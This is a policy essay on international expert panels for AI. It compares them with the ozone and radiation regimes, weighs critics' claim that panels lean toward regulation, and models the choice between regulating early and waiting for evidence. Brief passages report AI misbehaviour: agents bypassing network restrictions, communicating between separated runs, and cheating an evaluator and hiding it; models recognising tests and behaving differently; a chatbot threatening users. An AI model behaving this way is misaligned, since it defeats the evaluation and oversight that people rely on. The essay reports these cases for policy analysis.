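Even the Montreal Protocol's fast procedure may be too slow for AI, because AI's capabilities are changing quickly, while the chlorine in a CFC molecule is as destructive as it was in 1987. A proposed adjustment needs six months' notice before the meeting and normally six more months to take effect, so the process normally takes at least a year. If the length of the software tasks that AI agents can do kept doubling at the rate the UN Panel reports, it would double about seven to 12 times in the four years that may pass between ozone assessments.

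Pouget and colleagues also argue that areas of scientific agreement on AI keep shifting as companies release new systems and people use them in new ways, so a panel may have to revise a finding before governments have acted on it. Annual reports help, but legislators cannot rewrite a law every year. The parties to the ozone treaty dealt with a similar problem by fixing the goal of eliminating the chemicals and leaving the schedule open to revision. AI legislators would likewise need to separate the parts of a rule meant to last from those they expect to update.

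#### Military value

Military forces used CFCs and halons, a related group of chemicals, but no government expected these chemicals to decide the outcome of a war. Because many governments do expect this of AI, they have more to lose by disclosing what their systems can do or by accepting limits that a rival might evade. The UN Panel's mandate avoids this problem by excluding military AI.

Radiation protection is a somewhat encouraging precedent. UNSCEAR included American and Soviet scientists throughout the Cold War, and states agreed on protection for workers while they continued to build nuclear weapons. However, dose limits did not restrict anyone's arsenal. With frontier AI, the same training that enables a model to write software for a bank also enables it to help attack one. Rules on how companies sell and monitor civilian products could follow the radiation precedent, but a restriction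 on training the most capable models would directly affect military strength.

#### No mature discipline

The ICRP could lower its limit with some confidence because researchers had followed tens of thousands of atomic bomb survivors for decades and estimated each person's dose. No comparable data exist for AI. Pouget and colleagues note that nobody systematically collects and publishes information on what current systems can do and how they affect people. An AI panel trying to estimate how often a certain capability leads to harm would have few cases to count, mostly involving models that have since been replaced.

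Ozone scientists were also very uncertain about harm, but governments were still able to regulate because they knew exactly what they were restricting. Officials could count tonnes of CFCs, and a ban meant the same thing in every country. Radiation inspectors can read a worker's exposure from a badge. AI has no accepted unit of danger, and test results depend on the tools, instructions and safeguards used with the model. To follow the ozone example, legislators would have to find something about frontier AI that inspectors can measure and that has a reasonably stable relationship to the harm.

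## The argument that expert panels lean towards regulation

Assessments can lead to binding rules, as they did on ozone and radiation, so it matters whether the experts who write them favour rules before they look at the evidence. Several free-market critics think these experts do, and expect an "IPCC for AI" to encourage regulation for reasons that have little to do with how dangerous AI is, such as who sits on the panel, what its members have to look for and who reads its reports.

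### The argument and its premises

James Broughel, a senior fellow at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, objects that the IPCC stresses risks and plays down positive trends, that its scientists feel pressure to conform, and that governments can fill its author teams with ideological allies. His colleague Jessica Melugin, in an opinion article for Fox News, adds the "knowledge problem", which is that no small group can comprehend everything engineers, users and entrepreneurs collectively know. In *AI hysteria is out of control*, Lewis wrote in October 2023 that the most misleading claims about AI came from experts and that a panel of experts would therefore give their fears official standing, and he called the IPCC a "debate-ender".

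These critics wrote short opinion pieces, but their points combine into a more careful argument with six premises:

1. People who worry about a risk are more likely to seek and win a place on a panel that studies it.
2. A panel whose task is to look for risks will find some.
3. The public blames experts for dangers they missed, but rarely for benefits that their warnings prevented.
4. Consensus procedures push sceptics to the margins.
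5. No small group can hold the dispersed knowledge that markets use, so panels overrate what central control can achieve.
6. Panels report to governments, whose main tool is rules.

If all this is true, even a panel of honest and competent people could favour regulation more than the evidence warrants. The argument does not depend on Lewis's further accusation that experts are self-interested, or on his mistaken claim that Suleyman and Schmidt wanted a panel to regulate AI, a role they had ruled out.

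In a milder version of the argument, the lean is a fault that good design can correct. Writing for an American taxpayers' group, Nabil (2025), in *How the UN Can Play a Constructive but Limited Role*, told the UN that the UN's panel should show divergent views on disputed questions, offer options without dictating outcomes and practise "regulatory restraint". He supported a panel on those terms. The American government was less accommodating. Its representative, according to the United Nations, urged the organisation to return to its core missions "rather than attempt to regulate or stifle" technologies that would determine economic and strategic competition.

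### Who sits on the panels

Even a modest difference in who applies can change a panel's membership. Suppose 30% of qualified researchers consider a danger grave and are twice as likely as the others to apply. They would make up 46% of the applicants, and an official who picked 40 applicants at random would appoint about 18 from this group, instead of the 12 expected if all researchers were equally likely to apply.

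The leaders of the AI panels fit the critics' description. When the UN Panel released its preliminary report, Yoshua Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, and Maria Ressa called the risks too high, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Few powerful technologies could come with such a guarantee, and someone less worried might have asked how likely the harm was.

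But worry is also common among AI researchers who sit on no panel. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in late 2023. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. A panel drawn at random from this group would include many worried people, so their presence alone does not show that anyone chose them for their views.

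The wider membership is also more mixed than the leadership. Four of the UN Panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, and Ukraine complained that the Russian member helps to manage a leading state-owned bank. The Safety Report's senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could escape human control, and the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects modest gains from AI. Good evidence for a selection effect exists among the chairs, but little exists for the rest.

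Lewis's charge of self-interest complicates the prediction. He cites reports that an organisation tied to leading AI firms paid the salaries of more than a dozen fellows in American congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, and he thinks the firms want licences that would protect them from smaller rivals. But a company may instead want no rules at all. Ahmed likewise reports links between the UN Panel's donors and the backers of OpenAI and Anthropic. These links are grounds for suspicion, but they do not show whether the donors would prefer more regulation or less.

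### What a panel has to look for

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a narrow scope, which covers the capabilities, emerging risks and safety of general-purpose AI but not its benefits. A minister who relied on it alone would learn much more about the harm AI might do than about the benefits that would be lost by restricting it. The UN Panel's mandate, by contrast, includes opportunities, and its executive summary opens with them. One of its examples is AlphaFold, an AI system that has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins.

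The Safety Report has reached some reassuring conclusions despite its narrow mandate. The Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report* lists several from the 2026 edition. The report found limited evidence that malicious actors were using AI to manipulate people, and no clear evidence that chatbots cause mental health problems. It cited studies from Denmark and the United States in which a job's exposure to AI had no effect on total employment. It also concluded that AI could not yet carry out every stage of a cyberattack by itself, or act alone for long enough to escape human control.

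Some of this caution proved excessive. The report projected from the trend at the time that AI could complete software tasks lasting several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. By December 2026, the strongest models often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The report had underestimated the pace of change, whereas critics expect people looking for danger to overestimate it.

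Critics have a better example in how the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI treats mental health. In its executive summary, the Panel writes that sycophantic AI "has been linked to" severe incidents, "including documented deaths". The full chapter is more careful, reporting allegations in court cases that chatbots' failures led to deaths. The deaths are certain but their cause is disputed, which a reader of the summary could easily miss. The same summary overstated what self-driving laboratories had achieved, so not all of its errors are alarmist.

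### Blame for missed dangers and false alarms

Experts sometimes face punishment for reassuring people. In 2009 an earthquake killed more than 300 people in and around the Italian city of L'Aquila. Government advisers had met six days earlier, and prosecutors said the meeting had given residents false comfort. In 2012 a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. An appeal court cleared the scientists two years later, but other advisers had seen that they could be prosecuted if they reassured people and were unlucky.

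Scientists have also been attacked for false alarms. *Climate change prediction*, a 2013 study by Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues of whether climate scientists exaggerate, describes a case from February 1992. NASA scientists had measured very high levels of a chlorine compound over the Arctic and warned that an ozone hole could open there that spring. The chemistry was sound, but late winter was warmer than expected, so the cloud particles on which the ozone-destroying reactions take place did not form. The Washington Times accused NASA of creating panic for ideological reasons, and a scientist at another federal agency implied that the work was "Chicken Little research". A NASA spokesman said the agency would not put out another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". A severe Arctic ozone hole appeared in 2011.

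Brysse and colleagues think such attacks have made scientists more cautious. Neil Harris, an ozone chemist who contributed to two IPCC reports, told them that industry had "absolutely vilified" Ben Santer, the lead author of the 1995 chapter that attributed warming to human activity. Harris said later authors had become more careful as a result. The researchers knew of no comparable case of environmentalists attacking scientists for not being dramatic enough. Their article does show other scientists criticising the IPCC for excessive caution, but a colleague's criticism in a journal is milder than a newspaper campaign.

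The claim that nobody is blamed for lost benefits is also too strong. In 1988 AIDS activists protested outside the headquarters of the US Food and Drug Administration because it was slow to approve treatments, and the agency later created faster procedures. People who would have gained from an AI tool that nobody built cannot organise in the same way, because they do not know who they are. But AI developers and investors know what a restriction would cost them and have the money to publicise it, so a panel that exaggerated the danger of frontier AI could expect strong public criticism.

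### Whether the IPCC exaggerates

Broughel and Melugin base much of their case on the IPCC's alleged pessimism. Brysse and colleagues tested that charge by gathering earlier comparisons of IPCC projections with what happened, and found more understatement than exaggeration. In 2001 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Its projections also left out the greenhouse gases that could be released by thawing permafrost, which holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere. However, the first report, in 1990, projected more warming than followed, and the next three together were about right on temperature.

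The researchers call this pattern "erring on the side of least drama". They argue that scientists value restraint and so demand stronger evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a dull one. They acknowledge that they examined only a small share of climate projections, and the records they used covered fairly short periods. Their explanation also rests partly on interviews, in which scientists may have remembered their own caution more readily than their mistakes.

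Critics can also point to *How Groupthink, Misinformation, And Lack Of Self-Correction Undermined Climate Science* (Pielke, 2023), which argues that the IPCC went wrong in 2013 when it treated a scenario called RCP8.5 as the only legitimate baseline for research. Scientists use such scenarios to estimate the effects of a given level of emissions. RCP8.5 assumes very high emissions that would lead to more than 4°C of warming by 2100, whereas current policies point to about 2.8°C. Studies that presented RCP8.5 as the expected future without new policies therefore made that future look worse than it now appears.

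How the IPCC summarises its findings is also disputed. PJ Media's *IPCC Exaggerates Climate Catastrophe But Not for the Reason You Might Think* (2026) quotes Pielke on a study by Galiani and colleagues, who had three AI systems score the language of six IPCC reports and their press coverage over 33 years. They found that the tone grew consistently stronger from the technical chapters to the summary, and again from the summary to the media. The conservative website takes this as proof of exaggeration. But some of the increase may arise because a summary selects the findings that matter most to governments, and a severe drought matters more to them than an uneventful season.

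These findings are compatible because they concern different steps. Scientists can underestimate how fast ice melts at a given temperature, assume too high a level of emissions and then write a summary more dramatic than their chapters. Brysse and colleagues, for example, counted it as a sign of understatement that emissions in the 2000s had followed the IPCC's worst case, but emissions growth later slowed. Anyone judging whether an AI panel exaggerates would likewise have to check separately its forecasts of capability, its assumptions about how people will use AI and the wording of its summary.

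### What consensus removes

Pielke blames groupthink for the choice of RCP8.5 and says that climate scientists who were also activists encouraged it. Agreement within a group can keep a mistake from being corrected, since a member who doubts a shared assumption has to persuade all the others. The UN Panel is exposed to this because it did not publish minority views. Britain had asked the new members to say publicly how they would handle disagreements.

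Consensus can also remove the most alarming views. For its 2007 report, the IPCC had to estimate how much the ice sheets of Antarctica and Greenland would add to the sea level. New observations showed that parts of the West Antarctic sheet were changing much faster than the models had simulated. The panel could not agree on how to project this, so it assumed that the ice would keep flowing at about its recent rate and projected a sea level rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100. Individual scientists soon published estimates of up to two metres. By 2021 the top of the IPCC's likely range was about one metre. The 2007 range had therefore been too low, though two metres was still well above what most experts considered likely.

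A rule that requires broad agreement works against members whose views are far from the middle of the group, in either direction. Ressa told reporters that the UN Panel had deliberately been cautious and had included only findings with a broad scientific consensus, according to The National. If 18 of a panel's 40 members consider a danger grave, they cannot put a dramatic warning in the report without convincing some of their colleagues, but they can keep out a sentence that dismisses the danger. Consensus makes a panel lean towards regulation only if its typical member already does, so this part of the argument depends on how the members were chosen.

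### Dispersed knowledge

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic account of the knowledge problem in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and thousands of manufacturers use less of it. None of them needs to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for tin. The price reflects information that no planner could gather, because that information is spread among people who each know only their own business. Melugin applies this to AI and concludes that markets will handle its surprises better than committees will.

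Experts do struggle to keep up. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, reports IPCC figures showing that about 1,000 publications were relevant to the IPCC's first assessment, more than 500,000 to its sixth and more than 1.5 million to its seventh, which is under way. Economy-wide productivity, on which the UN Panel reached no conclusion, depends on decisions by millions of firms.

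However, prices reflect only the costs that buyers or sellers bear. If a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital, the developer and its paying customers may lose nothing, and the model's price stays the same. A few companies also hold the most important facts about dangerous capabilities and can keep them secret, so this knowledge is not dispersed in Hayek's sense. Those companies may share little with an outside panel, but little of what they know reaches the market either.

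Hayek was writing about planners who would decide how to use a country's resources. A panel that estimates how often safeguards fail has a much smaller job, and the ozone treaty's technology panel did similarly limited work well by recruiting people from the industries concerned. Hayek's argument is more useful as a warning to legislators. It gives them reason to state the result they want, such as keeping a model's weights from thieves, and let companies work out how to achieve it. It should also make critics less sure that regulation will do more harm than good, since they would need the same dispersed knowledge to predict that.

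### Expert reviews that reassured

Expert panels sometimes find a controversial technology safe, which is evidence against the claim that they always lean towards regulation. Genetically modified crops are the clearest example. Velasco and colleagues describe how decades of studies in toxicology, epidemiology and agriculture led bodies such as the World Health Organization and the US National Academies to conclude that approved crops posed no greater health risk than conventional ones. The National Academies' committee considered some 900 publications for its 2016 report. The bodies reached this conclusion while many consumers and environmental groups were demanding restrictions.

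The finding concerns crops that regulators had already screened, so it does not show that screening was unnecessary. It also had limited effect on the law. In 2015 more than half of the EU's member states used a new right to keep such crops out of all or part of their territory. Governments that wanted restrictions adopted them without support from the main expert reviews, which suggests that voters and farmers had more influence than scientists.

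A body created to study a single danger can reach a similar result. UNSCEAR, the UN's committee on atomic radiation, reported in 2021 that nobody had documented any harm to Fukushima residents' health directly attributable to radiation from the 2011 nuclear accident. It did not expect future cancers from the radiation to be detectable in the statistics.

Experts who begin by calling for restrictions can also change their minds. In 1974 leading molecular biologists asked their colleagues to pause certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The US National Institutes of Health issued strict guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them within three years, as scientists found that the work was safer than many had feared. They could learn this because laboratories continued the research under controls. An AI panel could revise its views in the same way only if it reviewed its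 earlier warnings and recorded which had come true.

### What the UN Panel's key points favour

The best place to test whether the UN Panel favours regulation is section 3.7 of its preliminary report, on management and governance, which contains 12 key points. Sorting them by the remedy that each one favours gives this count:

| What the point favours | Number of points | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
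| Better measurement | 7 | Weak evaluation methods, tests of whole systems, agents, human oversight, the effects of existing instruments |
| Capacity building | 2 | Skills and supporting institutions, unequal access to frontier AI |
| Dialogue | 2 | Talks between developers, states and scientists, and a UN platform for them |
| Binding rules together with voluntary measures | 1 | The "balanced approach" |
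| Binding rules alone | 0 | |
| Voluntary measures alone | 0 | |

Each point counts once. Where the Panel only describes a gap, the point counts towards the remedy that would most directly fill it. For example, the statement that capabilities are growing faster than the ability to measure them counts as favouring measurement.

Another reader could classify some of these points differently. The Panel complains that human oversight is not yet a "measurable requirement", and governments usually impose requirements by law. It also calls existing governance instruments "insufficient" and concentrated in companies, which could be a reason for more legislation. Reclassifying both points would bring the number that favour binding rules, at least in part, to three of the 12. A single line also counts as much as a long paragraph in this tally.

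Section 3.7 is one of seven sections on the Panel's findings, and the others also contain some policy. In the section on human rights and democracy, the Panel writes of "regulating the persuasion and manipulation of machinery itself, not just its outputs", which is closer to a call for rules than anything in the section on governance. Better measurement could also lead to regulation later, because legislators need reliable tests before they can require developers to pass them. But insurers, customers and companies making voluntary commitments need such tests too, so a preference for measurement does not amount to a hidden preference for law.

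### Recommending, framing and providing cover

Critics who accuse expert panels of leaning towards regulation may mean that panels recommend regulation, that they describe AI in a way that makes regulation look like the natural response, or that governments use panels' reports to justify rules they already wanted. The evidence for these claims differs.

The claim that the AI panels recommend regulation is weak. The Safety Report makes no specific policy recommendations. The UN Panel endorses a "balanced approach", which covers voluntary measures as well as binding law. A few sentences elsewhere go further, but they depart from the panel's mandate, and most of the section where readers would expect recommendations is about something else.

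The claim about framing is more convincing. The UN Panel's first main finding is that AI capabilities are advancing faster than the ability to measure or govern them. This wording suggests that governance needs to catch up. The Panel could have written, just as accurately, that AI has advanced faster than anyone's knowledge of which rules work, and some readers would have taken that as a reason to hold off on regulating. Its summary also warns of "rapid, unchecked deployment" and says that gaining the full benefits of AI "requires good governance". Governance includes much more than law, but many readers will think of law first.

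Journalists and UN staff can strengthen this impression. Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* says the Panel found that independent evaluation, international cooperation and common standards "are needed". In its executive summary, the Panel describes evaluation methods as underdeveloped and institutions for independent assessment as embryonic, but does not call for common standards. An official who read only the article would think the Panel had gone further than it does in its summary.

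Other critics think the framing pushes policy in different directions. Bradley McNeil argues in Tech Policy Press that the UN treats the worldwide spread of AI as inevitable and that the Panel's report promotes both this spread and the private investment it requires. Tucker and colleagues complain that the Panel undervalues laws already in force, such as the EU's AI Act and China's rules on generative AI. They fear this could push states towards "reckless, discretionary interventions" and give the example of an American export-control order in June 2026, which forced Anthropic to disable two models worldwide for 18 days. The order came before the report, so the report cannot have caused it. These differing complaints make it harder to argue that the Panel's framing leads every reader to the same policy, though they do not prove that the Panel is balanced.

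Governments would be using a panel as cover if they credited it with a decision that its findings did not settle. António Guterres came close to this at the launch when, according to UN News, he said "The science is here" and told governments "do not wait". The Panel had found thin evidence on the effectiveness of governance instruments, so he went beyond its findings in calling for common rules. *AI explained* (Dickinson, 2026), a UN article about the report, does something similar in its subtitle, "Why the world needs to act now". Some supporters of expert panels also expect rules to follow. Frazier's *Prioritizing International AI Research* treats research on risk as the first step of a "research-regulation cycle".

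Guterres does not make laws, however, and lawmakers have shown little need for a scientific panel to justify regulation. China introduced binding rules on generative AI in 2023 and the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, both before the first full edition of the Safety Report. Melugin expects Europe to use a global panel against American companies and cites billions of dollars in fines on Amazon, Google and Meta. But European authorities imposed those fines under competition and data-protection law, without help from a scientific panel. A panel's report could still make a bill easier to pass, and some government will probably use one in this way. So far there is more evidence that officials want to use reports this way than that a report has changed a law.

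Governments also differ in what they want from the panels. China asked the UN Panel to treat capacity building as a "core issue", and other developing countries wanted fair access to the technology. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* reports that the United States opposed all multilateral AI governance initiatives in a Security Council debate the day before the Dialogue opened. So the premise that governments naturally respond to risk with rules is least reliable for the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. A government may also cite a panel's unfinished work as a reason to delay regulation.

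### Alternatives a panel could compare

None of the 12 key points on governance covers liability, insurance, defensive technology or leaving the law as it is. This omission supports the claim about framing better than any single phrase, because readers are unlikely to choose an option that nobody has described. A panel could assess these options without recommending any if it asked the same questions about each: how much harm it would prevent, how certain that is, what it would cost and how easily a government could reverse it.

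Liability makes developers pay for harm after it happens, which gives them a reason to use what they know to prevent it. A panel could examine whether victims can prove which system harmed them and whether developers could afford to pay. If an accident caused $100 billion of damage and the company responsible had only $10 billion, it would pay at most a tenth of the cost, so it might take too little care beforehand. In that case, liability would work better for common, limited harms than for catastrophes.

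Insurance could deal with part of this problem and answer Melugin's concern about dispersed knowledge. An insurer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to find out which developers are careful and charge the others more. But insurers need records of past losses, and frontier AI has few. When the American nuclear industry began, private insurers would not cover the worst accidents, so Congress capped the operators' liability in 1957 and promised public money above the insured amount. A panel could estimate which AI losses insurers can price and which taxpayers would have to cover.

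Defensive technology reduces the damage that people can do with AI without restricting the AI itself. The UN Panel's sources include Mozilla's account of using an Anthropic model to strengthen the security of its Firefox browser. To judge how far this approach can go, a panel would have to compare how quickly defenders fix flaws with how quickly attackers exploit them. Defence is likely to help more with software, which companies can update in days, than with a new pathogen that requires a vaccine.

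If governments do nothing, existing law still applies, so fraud remains a crime and companies are still liable for unsafe products. Juan Londono, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, argues for light regulation because rigid rules could stifle a fast-moving technology before people understand its benefits. A panel could test his view by estimating what harm would occur under current law, how much of it courts and companies would correct, and whether any of it would become irreversible in the meantime. It also needs that estimate to judge the other options, since the benefit of a new rule is the harm it prevents beyond what existing law and ordinary caution would have prevented.

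## The argument that waiting for agreed evidence delays regulation

Other critics fear that expert panels will make regulation come too late. A minister who does not want to regulate can say that the scientists have not finished. The scientists may take a long time to agree, and may then agree only on a mild claim. This criticism is compatible with the claim that panels lean towards regulation, because a panel can alarm the public and still give a government an excuse to order another study instead of passing a law.

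### The evidence dilemma

Both AI panels describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early risks a bad rule and waiting risks serious harm. Bengio and colleagues say it arises because AI systems improve rapidly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI attributes part of the lag to problems with testing. Models can memorise the answers to public tests, and some can recognise a test and behave differently during it. Agents that work for long periods without supervision are even harder to evaluate. The Panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and expects that tougher tests, research on models' inner workings and monitoring after release will help.

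The British scholar David Collingridge described a similar problem in 1980. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its effects. By the time they know the effects, changing it has become expensive. With frontier AI, a company may also have replaced a model by the time researchers understand it.

Most experts who took part in *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey on European AI policy, expected AI to outstrip governments' capacity to regulate it within a decade. One of them objected that regulation does not always lag, because its purpose is to set out values that new technologies have to meet. Laws against fraud and discrimination, for instance, apply to a new model as soon as a company releases it. The dilemma over whether to wait for evidence is greatest for dangers that nobody has yet observed and that existing law does not cover.

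### Demands for proof

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that a high bar of evidence favours inaction because the available evidence is skewed. Companies decide what to disclose. After Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Researchers also learn more about harms that are easy to measure. They can readily detect open prejudice in a model's answers but may miss subtler associations that remain after developers train the open prejudice away.

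A clean safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986, and Casper and colleagues note that this record led engineers to neglect warnings. Even if each flight had carried a 10% chance of disaster, the chance of nine safe flights would have been 39%. A regulator who waits for observed harm will therefore tend to overlook the risk of rare disasters.

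Casper and colleagues use three quotations to show how old the demand for more evidence is. One comes from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against climate action, and one from members of Congress who opposed a California AI bill in 2024. Industries that faced rules on acid rain and the ozone layer also argued that the science was too uncertain. S. J. Green, who led research at British American Tobacco while it was resisting regulation, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

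The similar wording does not show that people who ask for more evidence on AI are wrong, since the evidence may be thin. Tobacco is also a poor example of a panel causing delay. The US Surgeon General's advisory committee concluded in January 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer in men, and Congress required warning labels the following year. The industry kept asking for proof after the committee's report, but the report made that position harder to defend.

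The history of acid rain policy supports this argument better. Congress set up a ten-year research programme on acid rain in 1980, and for most of the decade the Reagan administration opposed new controls, arguing that scientists needed to learn more. Congress finally passed controls in 1990, before the programme had published its final assessment. But the administration and senators from coal states had also objected to the cost, so they would probably have resisted controls even without a research programme to cite.

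### California's year of waiting

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive frontier AI models to guard against catastrophic misuse and be able to shut the models down. He said the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science", and he asked three academic and policy leaders to prepare a report.

The following June, their group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which took no position on any particular bill but recommended more disclosure by companies, reporting of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers. Exactly a year after his veto, Newsom signed a law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and that protects employees who raise concerns.

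The expert review did not prevent regulation and may have made a law easier to pass, but supporters of the first bill lost a year and some of its stronger provisions. Newsom might have vetoed that bill anyway, given the industry's opposition, so it is hard to say how much of the delay came from the wish for expert advice. The review was also short and written for a single government that had the power to act on it. An international panel would publish reports on a continuing basis, so a government could always wait for the next one.

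### Time to agreement

Experts also need time to agree. If two members of a 40-person panel become convinced of a danger each month, half the panel accepts it after ten months, but a chair who wants 36 members behind the finding has to wait 18 months. Members who were convinced early may also soften the wording to win over the others, so that the finding says only what the more doubtful members will accept.

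Requiring consensus would also delay reassuring findings. A panel can avoid much of the wait by reporting after ten months that its members are evenly divided and explaining why. The UN Panel could do this without new powers because its mandate covers disagreement as well as consensus.

Waiting matters more when the subject changes quickly. The UN Panel gives a doubling time of four to seven months for the software tasks that agents can complete. Dividing the months between reports by that time gives the number of doublings between them, a rough measure of how much the subject has changed.

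| Interval | Doublings, at one every seven months | Doublings, at one every four months |
|---|---|---|
| Two months | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| One year | 1.7 | 3 |
| Six years, roughly an IPCC cycle | 10.3 | 18 |

Over six years, task length would grow more than 1,200-fold at the slower rate and about 260,000-fold at the faster one. These figures are not a forecast, since the trend may not last that long. But they show that a panel on the IPCC's timetable would describe systems that companies had long since replaced, and that even a yearly report can be well out of date before the next one appears.

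Some findings go out of date more slowly. The UN Panel's observation that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models could stay true for many generations. A legislator who wants a rule to last has reason to rely more on such findings about companies and institutions than on a test score.

### Updates between annual reports

Both panels have tried to report more often. The International AI Safety Report introduced shorter "Key Updates" because the field was changing too quickly for one report a year, according to PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). The first, on capabilities and risks, came out on 15 October 2025. PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) announced another on 25 November, covering technical safeguards and risk management. No further update appears to have followed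 the full edition of February 2026, so by early December 2026 governments that relied on this series had an account ten months old. In ten months, the length of tasks that AI systems can complete would have gone through 1.4 to 2.5 doublings.

The UN Panel has been quicker once. Its brief on the breach of Hugging Face's systems came out in September, about two months after the breach, which Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026) dates to July. That was in time for world leaders to have it during the General Assembly's main week. The Panel could move fast partly because no UN body had to approve its findings, as the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) explains. The Panel had planned other briefs on subjects such as child safety, the environment and governance instruments, but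 a second does not appear to have come out by early December.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Thematic Brief on AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* also depended on information that the Panel had no power to demand. It reports that OpenAI's agents had bypassed network restrictions, communicated between runs that were meant to stay separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. If OpenAI and Hugging Face had disclosed as little as Microsoft did about Bing Chat, publishing faster would not have helped.

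### When waiting is worth it

An invented example shows what the choice between acting and waiting depends on. Suppose a type of AI system has a 10% chance of causing harm that a government values at 100. A rule would cost 4 and, if adopted now, would prevent 70% of the harm. On average, acting now is worth 0.1 × 70 − 4 = 3.

The government could instead wait until it knows whether the danger is real and adopt the rule only if it is. Let *r* be the share of the harm that the rule could still prevent by then. Waiting is worth 0.1 × (100*r* − 4), because the benefit and cost arise only in the one case in ten where the danger is real. This is more than 3, the value of adopting the rule now, if *r* is greater than 0.34. The government should therefore wait if a late rule would still prevent more than about half as much harm as an early one.

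If the chance of harm is only 3%, acting now is worth 0.03 × 70 − 4 = −1.9, which is worse than doing nothing. Waiting is then better for any value of *r*, because the government can still decline to act if a late rule would not be worth its cost. So two ministers who differ only on whether the chance is 3% or 10% may reasonably disagree about whether to regulate now.

This calculation is biased towards waiting, because it assumes that the government eventually learns the truth. In the 10% case with *r* at 0.4, waiting is worth 3.6, more than acting now. If researchers would recognise a real danger only 80% of the time, the value of waiting falls to 2.88, and acting now becomes the better choice. Researchers are more likely to miss a danger if models can recognise and evade their tests.

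A panel can estimate three of the numbers: the chance of harm, how much of the harm a rule would prevent, and how quickly the harm would spread or become irreversible, which determines *r*. A rough range may be enough. With these costs, acting now is better than never acting whenever the chance of harm is above 5.7%, so a panel confident that the chance lay between 10% and 30% would not have to agree on a single figure. It would still have to estimate *r* before a minister could tell whether waiting was better.

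The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has not yet published numerical estimates for the gravest risks. Its September brief gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control over AI, and the Panel found little evidence in its preliminary report on how well governance instruments work. The Panel also states that it does not treat this uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. A minister who treats the missing probability as zero is therefore making an assumption that the Panel did not make.

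No panel can supply the values of 100 and 4 from evidence alone. Economists can estimate what a rule would cost companies, but weighing that cost against the harm is risk management. Voters may also be willing to pay more than the average loss to avoid the worst case. Bengio told reporters that policy recommendations would politicise the UN Panel's work and "pollute" its ability to provide evidence (IPS, *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference*, 2026). On this view, the Panel cannot tell governments when they have waited long enough.

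### Early rules that last

People who prefer to wait point out that legislators often find it hard to repeal a mistaken law. In 1958 the US Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, however small the dose. Chemists later learned to detect far smaller traces, so the ban began to cover residues that posed almost no danger. Congress did not exempt pesticide residues until 1996. The rule was reasonable given what scientists knew in the 1950s, but it included no procedure for revising it as they learned more.

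Bommasani and colleagues also warn that early choices can shape a technology for a long time, citing the early internet as an example. This is a reason to write the first rules carefully, but also a reason not to leave everything to companies, whose early design choices can be just as hard to reverse. Five years without rules would let firms, customers and investors organise themselves around whatever the developers had chosen.

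*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends what it calls adaptive governance, in which institutions act on the best available evidence, state what they are unsure of, monitor the results and revise the controls. Legislators could do this by giving a rule an expiry date or requiring a review, much as the parties to the Montreal Protocol review their controls every four years.

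Suppose, in the invented example, that the government acts now but repeals the rule halfway through its life if the danger turns out not to be real. An unnecessary rule then costs 2 instead of 4. With a 10% chance of harm, the value of acting now rises from 3 to 4.8. With a 3% chance, it rises from −1.9 to just above zero. The gain disappears if companies that have paid to comply, or officials who enforce the rule, prevent its repeal.

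### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues propose separating substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but not process rules, because process rules can produce the missing evidence.

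"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" lists 15 measures for producing evidence about AI risks, including registering frontier models with the government, independent risk assessments, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By the paper's count in February 2025, the European Union had adopted nine in full and five in part. Britain and the United States had each fully adopted only one, a government institute that studies AI risks. Companies have a reason not to produce some of this evidence voluntarily. Lawyers commonly advise them against writing down dangers, because the documents could be used against them in court. A legal duty to keep records would counteract that incentive.

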